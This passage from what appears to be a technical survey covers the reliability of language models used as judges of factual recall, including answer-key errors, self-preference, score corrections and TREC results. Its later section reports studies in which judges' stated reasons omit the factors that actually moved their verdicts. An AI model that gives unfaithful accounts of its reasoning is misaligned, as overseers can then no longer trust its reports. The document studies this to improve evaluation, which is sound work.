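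The problem is probably much smaller now than the GPT-4o results suggest, since most current judges reason before they reply. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on random SciQ swaps, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. The paper nevertheless concludes that the problem persists in more capable models, and size alone didn't solve it.

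Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, are more pessimistic. They found a kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o's verdicts and human ones on 50 answers, compared with 0.90 between humans. In one case the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer under evaluation was also yes, but it repeated advice from the supplied passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o rejected the answer because the advice was dangerous.

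Sun and colleagues suspect that newer models may be even worse judges. They told GPT-5.2 to answer questions using only a given passage, and it scored about 31 points lower when the passage made implausible claims that contradicted its knowledge than when the passage matched that knowledge. That task didn't involve comparing an answer with a reference, so GPT-5's small losses as a judge are more direct evidence of how newer models judge.

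A prompt can address both kinds of error. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, tell their judge to assume that the reference fact is true, which should prevent rejections like the one in the Bing Russell case. They also forbid it to use outside knowledge or to count a fact as covered when the answer is merely compatible with it, which should prevent the *Giant Steps* error. The judge has to list the statements that support each match. The paper doesn't test how well these rules work.

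A judge that follows these rules will also follow a faulty answer key. Giving the judge a separate field for suspected errors in the key would help an evaluator correct them without those entries affecting the verdict.

### Incomplete answer keys

People who write an answer key can decide which facts matter, as the TREC assessors did when they marked nuggets as vital, but they rarely list them all. An incomplete key can make an answer's measured recall lower or higher than its true recall. Suppose 15 facts matter, the key lists 10 of them, and an answer covers 5 of those 10. Its measured recall is 0.5. If the answer also covers the five unlisted facts, its true recall is 10/15, or 0.67. If it covers none of them, its true recall is 5/15, or 0.33.

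An incomplete reference does more harm if the judge uses it to look for errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a judge looked for mistakes in news summaries. Its complaints became more precise when it could read the source article, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of that gain. A reference helped on questions with a single answer, but a summary leaves out most of an article, so a judge can mistake a correct sentence for an error because the reference doesn't mention it. Factual recall avoids this problem because it doesn't penalise extra facts.

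### Answer keys compiled from models' answers

A model can supply far more facts than a person has time to write down. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*VERIFACT*, 2025) built FactRBench, a benchmark with two kinds of answer key. For 649 questions that people had asked chatbots, they got four models to write answers, extracted the facts and kept those that a Google search supported. For 447 questions from Reddit, they extracted the facts from popular human answers.

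The table gives factual recall for seven of the twelve models they tested.

| Model | Supplied reference facts | Recall, models' facts | Recall, Reddit facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 68.4% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 123B | No | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | No | 64.1% | 16.3% |
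| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 58.0% | 14.4% |

Liu and colleagues warn that the first four scores in the third column may be inflated, because some of the reference facts came from those models. The Llama scores are some evidence that they are right. The 405B model beat the 70B model by ten points on the set that included some of its own facts, but scored slightly lower than the 70B model on the Reddit facts. The questions also differed between the two sets, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

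We can roughly estimate how large the advantage could be. The four models supplied similar numbers of facts, so about a quarter came from GPT-4o. If Liu and colleagues scored the same GPT-4o answer that supplied those facts, and left duplicates in the list, GPT-4o would cover that quarter automatically. It would then need to cover only about 69% of the other models' facts, close to Mistral's score, to reach 77.1% overall.

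Recall was much lower on the Reddit facts for every model. Liu and colleagues think this is because human answers are more diverse. A key compiled from models' answers therefore measures how much an answer resembles what models usually write, and it can't penalise an omission that all four models share.

Extraction can also drop a condition, as it did with the administrative documents that Schmidt and colleagues studied. Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer in which the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. An older extraction method kept only the fall in price. If the shortened statement became a reference fact, an answer that correctly included the condition would not entail it. Restoring the missing context to such facts by hand changed the fact-check verdict for a quarter of them.

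Liu and colleagues' extraction method, VeriFact, uses three models to find facts that lack context and then rewrites them. On answers chosen for having many such problems, 22.5% of the facts it extracted were still incomplete, compared with 41.7% for the next best method.

The judge that measured recall was Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models most affected by swapped references. Its short prompt instructs it to decide whether a paragraph supports a claim, but has no rule about outside knowledge. Because the facts had passed a search check, outside knowledge probably seldom led the judge to reject true matches, but it may have led the judge to accept facts that the answer omitted.

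Any answer key can also go out of date. One FactRBench question asks why English isn't the official language of the United States, but a presidential order gave it that status in March 2025.

### Answer keys built from retrieved sources

Jafari and colleagues take their reference facts from documents instead of models' answers. A program retrieves pages from sources such as Wikipedia or Google Search, a model extracts short facts from them, and a clustering step removes near-duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question (r) and for salience (s), which is how central the fact is to the topic. The weight of a fact is

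$$w = \alpha \cdot \frac{r-1}{4} + \beta \cdot \frac{s-1}{4}$$

where α and β set the importance of each rating. The weights then enter recall as they do in Dang and Lin's version of the nugget method. Suppose α and β are both 1, the Ellington and Armstrong facts get 5 on both scales, and the Evans and Coltrane facts get 3 on both. The weights are then 2, 2, 1 and 1, and covering the first two facts gives a recall of 4/6, or 0.67, instead of 0.5.

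The weights can't make up for facts that the extraction step missed. In the unweighted results, biographies written by six models covered only 3% to 11% of the facts about their subjects, so even the best model covered little more than one of about eleven facts. This may be partly because the extraction prompt asks for facts that offer new insights or something unusual and tells the model to avoid general statements. A good short biography consists largely of ordinary facts, which this prompt discourages.

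### When one model family has several roles

The same model, or several models from one company, may write the reference facts, the answers and the verdicts. GPT-4o had two of these roles in AutoNuggetizer.

An answer with the same origin as the key is likely to contain the same facts in similar words, so its recall is high even if the judge is perfect. A judge with the same origin as the key is unlikely to detect the key's errors, because it has probably learned the same falsehoods. A judge with the same origin as the answer may score it too highly, which researchers call *self-preference*. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a less visible connection, in which a judge inflates the scores of a model trained on text from the judge or a related model.

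Current models strongly prefer their own answers when they have no reference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight answers to each question. Every judge favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This happened even when the judges weren't told who had written each answer, and revealing the names reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 places.

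Fact matching leaves less room for taste, but yes-or-no criteria don't eliminate self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how often a judge wrongly passes an output that fails a criterion. They divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. The ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judges on instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, but the evidence was clear for only two.

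When the task was to predict whether code would pass a test, GPT-5's ratio was 20, partly because it made few mistakes (it was right 97% of the time). A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it the same way when judging, which would produce self-preference even without a preference for its own style.

On medical conversations, where grades were checked against a majority vote of five models, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about four points. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Self-preference was weaker on criteria about accuracy than on criteria about communication, which is encouraging for fact matching.

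### Does a reference reduce self-preference?

A reference should reduce self-preference by giving the judge a standard other than its own preferences. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports no significant self-preference among judges that had reference answers, and attributes this to the references. The judges were models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images, then scored their own and one another's captions, once with human captions as references and once without. The self-preference score is how many standard deviations a model's rating of its own captions is above the other judges' ratings, after adjusting for how high each judge's ratings are overall.

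| Judge | Without references | With references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

All twelve models favoured themselves both with and without references, and references lowered the score for some and raised it for others. The increases may be partly an effect of the measure. If references make the other judges agree more closely, the standard deviation shrinks, and the same gap produces a higher score. Rating a caption's quality also depends more on taste than deciding whether an answer contains a fact. References may therefore still reduce this bias in fact matching, but the results show that adding one doesn't guarantee impartiality.

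Using a judge from a different company may not be enough either. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges rated text with low perplexity (text the model can easily predict) higher than people did, whether or not the judges had written it. Models trained on similar data may predict one another's text as easily as their own.

Combining judges from several families helps more. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. But a panel can't remove GPT-4o's advantage on FactRBench, because that advantage comes from the reference facts. To remove it, an evaluator would have to score each model without the reference facts that model supplied.

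## From single verdicts to scores and rankings

Evaluations usually report an average score for each system and a ranking, not individual verdicts. You can't tell how far off these figures are from the judge's error rate alone. A judge that is often wrong can still rank systems well, and a judge can report nearly the right number of covered facts even if most of its links are false.

### How errors change factual recall

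The judge's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of covered facts that it accepts. This is the same as match recall, but different from d′, which signal detection theory also calls sensitivity. The judge's *specificity*, q, is the share of uncovered facts that it rejects.

Suppose an answer key has N facts and the true factual recall is r. The answer covers rN facts, and the judge accepts a share s of them. It doesn't cover the other (1 − r)N, and the judge wrongly accepts a share 1 − q of those. Adding the accepted facts and dividing by N gives the observed recall:

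$$r_{\text{obs}} = s\,r + (1-q)(1-r)$$

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a system with a true recall of 0.50 gets a measured recall of 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, and a system with a true recall of 0.30 gets 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. The better system still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14.

The gap shrinks by the same factor everywhere on the scale, because the formula is a straight line with slope

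$$J = s + q - 1$$

Here J is 0.7. Statisticians call J Youden's index, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A perfect judge has a J of 1, while a judge that guesses has a J of 0 and gives every system the same score on average.

Errors also move scores towards the true recall at which false and missed matches cancel out, which is 0.67 with these rates. The judge overrates systems below that point and underrates systems above it. For example, an answer that covers nothing scores 0.20, and one that covers everything scores 0.90.

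If we know the two rates, we can solve the formula for the true recall:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{obs}} + q - 1}{s + q - 1}$$

An observed recall of 0.55 becomes 0.35/0.7 = 0.50, and 0.41 becomes 0.21/0.7 = 0.30.

### When the order changes

A judge with a positive J ranks systems correctly, apart from chance, if its error rates are the same for all of them. Often the error rates differ. Suppose system A has a true recall of 0.50, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on its answers are both 0.9. A's observed recall is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. System B has a true recall of 0.45, but its long answers touch on many topics without stating the facts. The judge's sensitivity on them is still 0.9, but its specificity falls to 0.7. B's observed recall is 0.405 + 0.165 = 0.57, so it ranks above A. Self-preference could have the same effect.

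Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Gemma 3 12B answered 4.8 percentage points more questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored it 11.5 points lower. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so it could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones.

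These judges are very poor by the standards of fact matching. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a J of about 0.90 in Zhu's experiment with constructed science answers. A judge that good is unlikely to cause large reversals, but it can still change the order of two close systems.

### A right total from wrong links

A judge's precision and recall show directly how much it overcounts. If T is the number of real matches that the judge recorded, match recall is T divided by the number of real matches, and match precision is T divided by the number of reported matches. Dividing one by the other removes T:

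$$\frac{\text{reported matches}}{\text{real matches}} = \frac{\text{match recall}}{\text{match precision}}$$

The table applies this to the standard sets from the LongRecall experiment.

| Method and dataset | Match precision | Match recall | Reported ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, QAMPARI | 0.36 | 0.92 | 2.6 |
| Single prompt, RoMQA | 0.23 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| Single prompt, ExpertQA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
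| Pipeline with Gemini, QAMPARI | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| Pipeline with Gemini, ExpertQA | 0.52 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| Pipeline with Qwen, ExpertQA | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

On QAMPARI, the single prompt reported 2.6 times as many matches as there really were. It matched between 33% and 40% of the 5,687 reference facts, depending on how many of the matches shared by two or three methods were among its own. Dividing by 2.6 gives a true factual recall of about 13% to 15%. That estimate may be slightly low, because the sample seems to leave out facts that no method matched, and the generated facts may have covered a few of those.

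On ExpertQA, 57% of the single prompt's matches were false, but its total was only 7% too low because it happened to miss about as many real matches as it made false ones. The pipeline with Qwen made much more accurate links on the same dataset, but its total was 41% too low. An evaluator who compared only the totals would choose the single prompt, the less accurate method. In the jazz example, word overlap also got all four verdicts wrong but still produced the correct recall of 0.5.

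These ratios vary between answers because precision depends on how many facts an answer covers. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 overcounts by 10% when the true recall is 0.50. When the true recall is 0.10, the measured recall is 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, which is 2.7 times too high. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second answer leaves more uncovered facts that the judge can accept by mistake.

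### TREC 2024: reliable rankings, less reliable verdicts

The TREC evaluations are the best evidence of how well model judges rank real systems. In 2024, NIST assessors judged 45 systems' answers to 56 queries. For 36 queries, GPT-4o drafted the nuggets and an assessor edited them, which took about an hour per query. For the other 20, an assessor wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per query. The same assessor then labelled the answers without seeing any model's labels.

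Pradeep and colleagues compared the results with two automated versions. In the fully automatic version, models chose the relevant source documents, wrote the nuggets and labelled the answers. In the second, GPT-4o did only the matching, using the assessors' nuggets and the AutoNuggetizer prompt described earlier. The main score was the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully supported.

On the 36 queries with edited nuggets, the fully automatic ranking of the 45 systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.887 with the assessors' ranking. Ignoring ties, this means that about 56 of the 990 pairs of systems were reversed. But when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems on each query separately, tau averaged only 0.490, which means that about a quarter of the pairs were reversed. Automating only the matching raised this average to 0.662, or about one reversed pair in six. Much of the disagreement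 on single queries therefore came from which facts were in the answer key rather than from the matching.

Agreement was lower on the 20 queries with nuggets written from scratch, where the fully automatic method had a tau of 0.727 for the overall ranking. Having fewer queries explains part of the drop, since tau was also lower, at 0.826, on a subset of 20 queries with edited nuggets. Another reason may be that editing a model's draft kept the assessors' nuggets closer to the model's own.

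Averaging explains why the overall ranking was much better than the rankings for single queries. A query had fewer than nine vital nuggets on average, so one changed verdict moved a system's score on that query by about 0.12. The same change moved the average over 36 queries by only 0.003, and random errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the method can compare systems but isn't good enough to diagnose individual answers. No second assessor labelled the same answers, so it isn't clear how much higher than 0.662 two people would have scored.

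### Was GPT-4o stricter than the assessors?

The labels for the edited nuggets show where GPT-4o and the assessors differed.

| Label | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 35.6% | 27.2% |
| Partial support | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| No support | 57.9% | 54.1% |

GPT-4o chose "partial support" almost three times as often as the assessors did. They agreed on "full support" in 23.8% of cases. If we treat the assessors as correct and count only full support as a match, GPT-4o found 23.8 of the 35.6 percentage points that the assessors labelled full support, a sensitivity of 0.67. It wrongly gave full support in 3.4% of all cases, out of the 64.4% that the assessors labelled partial or none, so its specificity was 0.95.

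These rates give a J of 0.62, so a true gap of 0.10 between two systems would appear as a gap of about 0.06. A judge can miss a third of the matches and still rank systems well if it misses about the same share for each.

Pradeep and colleagues found GPT-4o somewhat stricter than the assessors, but this result depends on how much credit partial support receives. The average scores below are calculated from the label shares.

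| Credit for partial support | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.356 | 0.272 |
| Half | 0.389 | 0.366 |
| Full | 0.422 | 0.459 |

GPT-4o looks strict under the official rule, but the same labels would make it look lenient if partial support counted in full. Half credit gives the closest averages, but not necessarily the most accurate ranking.

### TREC 2025: a more lenient judge

In 2025, TREC replaced the short queries with requests of several sentences, which it calls narratives, and GPT-4.1 took over the matching. For 22 narratives, the assessors and GPT-4.1 both labelled answers from the same 20 systems, using the same edited nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues report higher scores with GPT-4.1 for all 20 systems. The average share of vital nuggets labelled as fully supported was 0.25 for the assessors and 0.34 for GPT-4.1.

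So the model was now more lenient than the assessors under the same rule that had made GPT-4o look strict. The model, the queries and the answering systems all changed between the two years, so the published scores can't separate their effects.

The assessors' and GPT-4.1's rankings still agreed fairly well. Tau, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.83, with 14 of 190 pairs of systems in opposite orders. In one of those pairs, the assessors gave the systems 0.22 and 0.18, while GPT-4.1 gave them 0.25 and 0.30. The top two systems also swapped places.

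The assessors' scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.39, and GPT-4.1's were more spread out, from 0.12 to 0.50. If GPT-4.1 had made errors at the same rates for every system, its scores would have been closer together than the assessors', because J can't be greater than 1. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have been more lenient with some systems than with others, and the better systems generally gained more. They may write more near misses that a lenient judge accepts.

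Upadhyay and colleagues found that the score for vital nuggets agreed best with the fully manual score when only the matching was automated. They also measured how many of a narrative's subtopics an answer covered. On that measure, the overall ranking agreed less well with the manual one when only the matching was automated than when a model also wrote the nuggets. One reason may be that a subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully supports just one of its nuggets. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of uncovered nuggets, and its errors are independent, a subtopic with three uncovered nuggets has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of being counted as covered.

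### Other tracks with an open model as judge

DRAGUN, another TREC track in 2025, had systems write 250-word reports to help readers decide whether to trust a news article. Assessors wrote 551 short reference answers for 30 articles and checked every report against them. In *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b repeat the checks. The ranking of 26 systems based on its checks had a tau of 0.872 with the assessors' ranking.

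The model and the assessors agreed on 86.7% of the separate verdicts, but the assessors had labelled 86.4% of all cases "none", so a judge that always answered "none" would have agreed almost as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50. The ranking was much better than the separate verdicts because each system's score combined 551 of them.

DRAGUN also had systems list ten questions that a careful reader should ask about each article. Matching these to the assessors' questions resembles matching generated facts to reference facts, and tau was only 0.678. A difference in procedure may explain part of the gap. For each reference question, the assessors checked only the one or two generated questions that other models had picked as most similar, whereas the judge checked all ten. The score used the best match, so the judge had more chances to record a false match.

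Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, also used gpt-oss-120b as a judge and varied how a model wrote the nuggets. On RAGTIME, a TREC track for long reports, tau with the official ranking ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8. Without ties, this means that about 20% of system pairs were reversed at the low end and 10% at the high end, so better nuggets could halve the number of ranking errors. Dietz and colleagues describe model judges as more lenient than people, as GPT-4.1 was. They warn that this leniency pushes strong systems' scores together near the top of the scale, which makes the systems hard to tell apart.

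### TREC 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did all the matching for the official coverage scores in the 2026 retrieval-augmented generation track. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of the seven systems the team entered, but there are no human matching labels to check the scores against.

The answer key had a large effect on the scores. On 25 narratives, the median system in the track fully covered 49% of the vital nuggets written by people but only 16% of those written by a model. The weakest three of the seven systems ranked in the same order with both keys. The other four changed places, but their scores differed by less than 0.02 with either key, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Kendall's tau counts a swap between two such systems as heavily as a swap between the best and the worst, so it can make a judge look unreliable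 when the systems' scores are too close to separate.

Other details of the scoring mattered more than these differences. Two narratives had no vital nuggets in the human key, which limited every system's score to 23/25, or 0.92. One of the weaker systems scored zero on a narrative because its revision step replaced a 922-word report with a single sentence. A zero on one of 25 narratives can lower a system's score by 0.04.

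Longer answers tended to score higher. Within a narrative, the rank correlation between length and coverage averaged 0.42 in one batch of 17 narratives with human-written criteria, and 0.72 with the model-written nuggets. Long answers probably contain more facts, but they also give a lenient judge more text to misread as a match. Zendel and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

Assessors also didn't always prefer the system with higher coverage. On the same 17 narratives, they compared whole answers and preferred one system to another on 13, although it covered fewer vital items (0.85 against 0.89). The preferred answers were easier to read, and people may also care about readability, so this result isn't evidence of matching errors. On the other 25 narratives, assessors favoured the system with higher coverage, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

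TREC Auto-Judge, a separate 2026 track, is testing newer judges directly. It collected rankings from automated judges until mid-October and will compare them with manual assessments after the TREC conference.

### Correcting a score with human labels

An evaluator can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of the facts the judge has checked, then put both estimates into the inverse formula. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in, for example, 95% of evaluations.

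The interval has to reflect uncertainty about the error rates as well as about the score. If the judge checks n facts, and people have labelled m₁ covered and m₀ uncovered facts, the variance of the corrected recall is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r_{\text{obs}}(1-r_{\text{obs}})}{n} + \frac{r^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-r)^2 q(1-q)}{m_0}\right]$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Dividing by J² makes the correction very imprecise when the judge is poor. The interval is seven times as wide at a J of 0.1 as at 0.7, even if the terms in brackets stay the same.

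A different method, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to make them more precise:

$$r = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{all}} - r_{\text{sample}})$$

Here ȳ is the factual recall measured by people on a random sample of facts. The other two terms are the judge's recall on the full set and on the same sample. If the judge's recall is lower on the full set than on the sample, the sample was probably a little too easy, so the method lowers the human estimate. The weight λ is larger for better judges. For a useless judge it is zero, and the human estimate stays unchanged.

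Suppose people measure a recall of 0.52 on the sample, and the judge's verdicts give 0.58 on the sample and 0.55 on the full set. With a λ of 0.7, the estimate is 0.52 − 0.7 × (0.58 − 0.55), or about 0.50.

To compare the methods, suppose the true recall is 0.50 and the judge from the earlier example checks 1,000 facts. People label 200 facts, half of which are covered.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% interval |
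|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 0.55 | ±0.03 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.50 | ±0.08 |
| Human labels alone | 0.50 | ±0.07 |
| PPI++ | 0.50 | ±0.05 |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but the interval doesn't contain the true value. Checking more facts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone. The correction saves work only if the evaluator has many more labels or can reuse the same error rates for other systems.

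These intervals assume that verdicts are independent, but facts from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the correct intervals are usually wider. Fiedler instead uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of the data with replacement, recalculates the score each time and measures how much it varies. For fact matching, each sample should consist of whole questions with all their facts, and a comparison of two systems should use the same sampled questions for both.

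### Reusing error rates can make a score worse

We can estimate the error rates once and apply them to every system only if the rates are the same for all of them. In the earlier example, the judge gave system A 0.50 and system B 0.57, although A was better by 0.05. If we measure the error rates on A's answers and use them for both systems, A stays at 0.50 and B rises to 0.59. The correction divides by J, so it widens the reversed gap.

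The same thing happened in Fiedler's tests. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −0.046 | −0.127 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −0.089 | −0.330 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.037 | −0.002 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.009 | +0.149 |

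On biology, the correction with shared error rates was further from the truth than the uncorrected verdicts. Its interval ran from −0.49 to −0.19, so it looked like strong evidence for the wrong system. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence, but the interval, from −0.64 to +0.53, was too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate favored the right system but made its lead three times too large. When J is close to zero, as it was for Gemma's answers, no formula can recover much from the verdicts.

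Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, and checking whether J differs between systems. A clear difference rules out using the same error rates for all systems, but the lack of one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the correction based on shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead although the two models were practically tied.

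Error rates from one year's evaluation may not apply to the next year's either. GPT-4o's rates at TREC 2024 were 0.67 and 0.95. Using them to adjust GPT-4.1's average score at TREC 2025 would raise it from 0.34 to about 0.47, further from the assessors' average of 0.25. An evaluator who changes the judge, the prompt or the kind of question needs new labels.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the labeller accepts half-covered facts such as the Coltrane one, the correction raises every score towards that labeller's standard, whereas a stricter labeller would lower the scores. The confidence interval doesn't include this difference between labellers. Measuring it requires at least two people to label some of the same facts.

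## Finding the cause of a wrong match

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong but don't show the cause, which an evaluator needs to know to fix the judge. The right fix depends on the cause. Forbidding outside knowledge won't stop self-mapping, and a stricter rule won't help a judge that writes its labels beside the wrong facts. In single-prompt matching, very different causes can produce the same output.

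### One false match, seven explanations

Suppose a judge reads the whole jazz answer and all four reference facts, and marks the Evans fact as covered. This is a false match, because the answer is about the saxophonist. To reach a verdict, the judge has to work out what the answer states (extraction), find a statement that could cover the fact (search), see how the two differ (comparison) and decide whether the overlap is enough (threshold). A single prompt leaves no record of these steps, only a label and perhaps a link. At least seven things could have gone wrong:

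| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The judge reduced the sentence to "Bill Evans played in Miles Davis's band" and lost the saxophone. |
| Search | The judge linked the reference fact to itself. |
| Comparison | The judge took the two musicians for one person. |
| Outside knowledge | The judge had learned in training that the pianist played with Davis. |
| Threshold | The judge registered the different instrument and accepted the fact anyway. |
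| Earlier verdicts | Accepting the Ellington and Armstrong facts made a third acceptance more likely. |
| Output | The judge wrote Armstrong's label a second time, in Evans's place. |

Ardestani and colleagues had this difficulty with their own single-prompt baseline, whose errors gave them few clues to the model's reasoning. A link to the saxophone sentence would help a little by showing that the judge didn't report a self-mapping, but most of the other explanations would remain.

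### Whether the judge's reasons help

Asking the judge to explain a wrong match may not reveal the cause. For example, the judge might write, "The answer states that Bill Evans played in Miles Davis's band." That sentence fits an error of extraction, comparison or threshold equally well, and a judge that relied on outside knowledge could also have written it.

A judge's reasons usually agree with its verdicts, but this is weak evidence that the reasons caused the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues asked judges for the verdict before the reason, then used a stronger model to assess whether each reason supported its verdict. Agreement was higher with the verdict first in seven of eight settings, although in that order the judges were fitting their reasons to verdicts they had already given. The study also found that joint checking made a small judge's reasons less consistent with its verdicts.

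A judge can also give a reason that supports a wrong verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and compared them with the choices of twelve judges. The judges could write reasons that were consistent with their own choices even when people had chosen differently. Asking for reasons didn't consistently bring the judges' choices closer to the human ones. However, there is more room for reasonable disagreement about which response is better than about whether an answer names the right Bill Evans.

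A judge's stated reason is more informative when it contradicts the verdict than when it agrees with it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines fact-checking judges that ruled for one side although their instructions let them answer that the evidence was mixed. When the judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling, they usually listed the counterevidence but still ruled for one side. Two open models did so less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A judge that listed the counterevidence had found it, so the error must lie in how it weighed the evidence or applied the rule.

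To learn whether a judge's stated reason reflects what drove its verdict, an experimenter has to change one thing and check whether the reason and the verdict both change. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose the better of two answers to 100 factual questions. They added a made-up label to each answer, such as the year it was written (2025 or 1950), and then swapped the labels. The table gives the net change in how often a judge chose the first answer.

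| Judge | Label | Change after the swap, in points | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Date | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Author's ethnicity | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | 3 | 46% |

GPT-4o's reasons never mentioned a label that shifted its choices by 30 points, while Qwen3's often mentioned one that made almost no difference. These judges are old by now, but *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026) found a similar omission in judges that used a publisher's record of replacements to check whether cited documents were still in force. After the experimenters deleted some entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts, usually without commenting on the missing entries. A judge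 that receives an incomplete list of generated facts along with the full answer might make the same mistake.

Requiring the judge to quote the text before giving a verdict is one way to tie the verdict to its evidence. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed five small open models pairs of summaries with false author labels, then revealed the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. When they first had to write notes with quotations that they could not edit later, they changed their verdicts in 5% to 22% of cases. This difference probably overstates the method's benefit, because the judges with fixed quotations had few preferences to revise. Most of the pairs were paraphrases of each other, and in a test without labels these judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties.

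A judge's written reason is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the cause of an error. Peng and colleagues found two error types in judges' explanations, partial satisfaction and requirement expansion. These describe what the judges wrote, and it would take an experiment to confirm that they caused the errors.

### Tests that change one thing

An evaluator can test the possible causes by altering the input and watching the verdict. Most of these tests need no human labels:

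| Test | What a bad result points to | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use the reference facts as the answer | Everything should match, so a rejection suggests muddled output or outside knowledge that contradicts the fact. | False matches and trouble with paraphrases |
| Use an unrelated answer | Nothing should match, so an acceptance suggests self-mapping or outside knowledge. | False matches between facts on the same topic |
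| Reorder the facts | A changed verdict suggests the influence of earlier verdicts, or slipped labels. | Errors that occur in every order |
| Rename the identifiers | A changed verdict suggests that the judge mixes up identifiers. | Errors about meaning |
| Re-run one fact alone | A changed verdict suggests that the other reference facts interfered. | Errors that need only one fact, such as a lenient threshold |
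| Replace a paraphrase with the reference's exact wording | If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the wording was the obstacle. | False matches |
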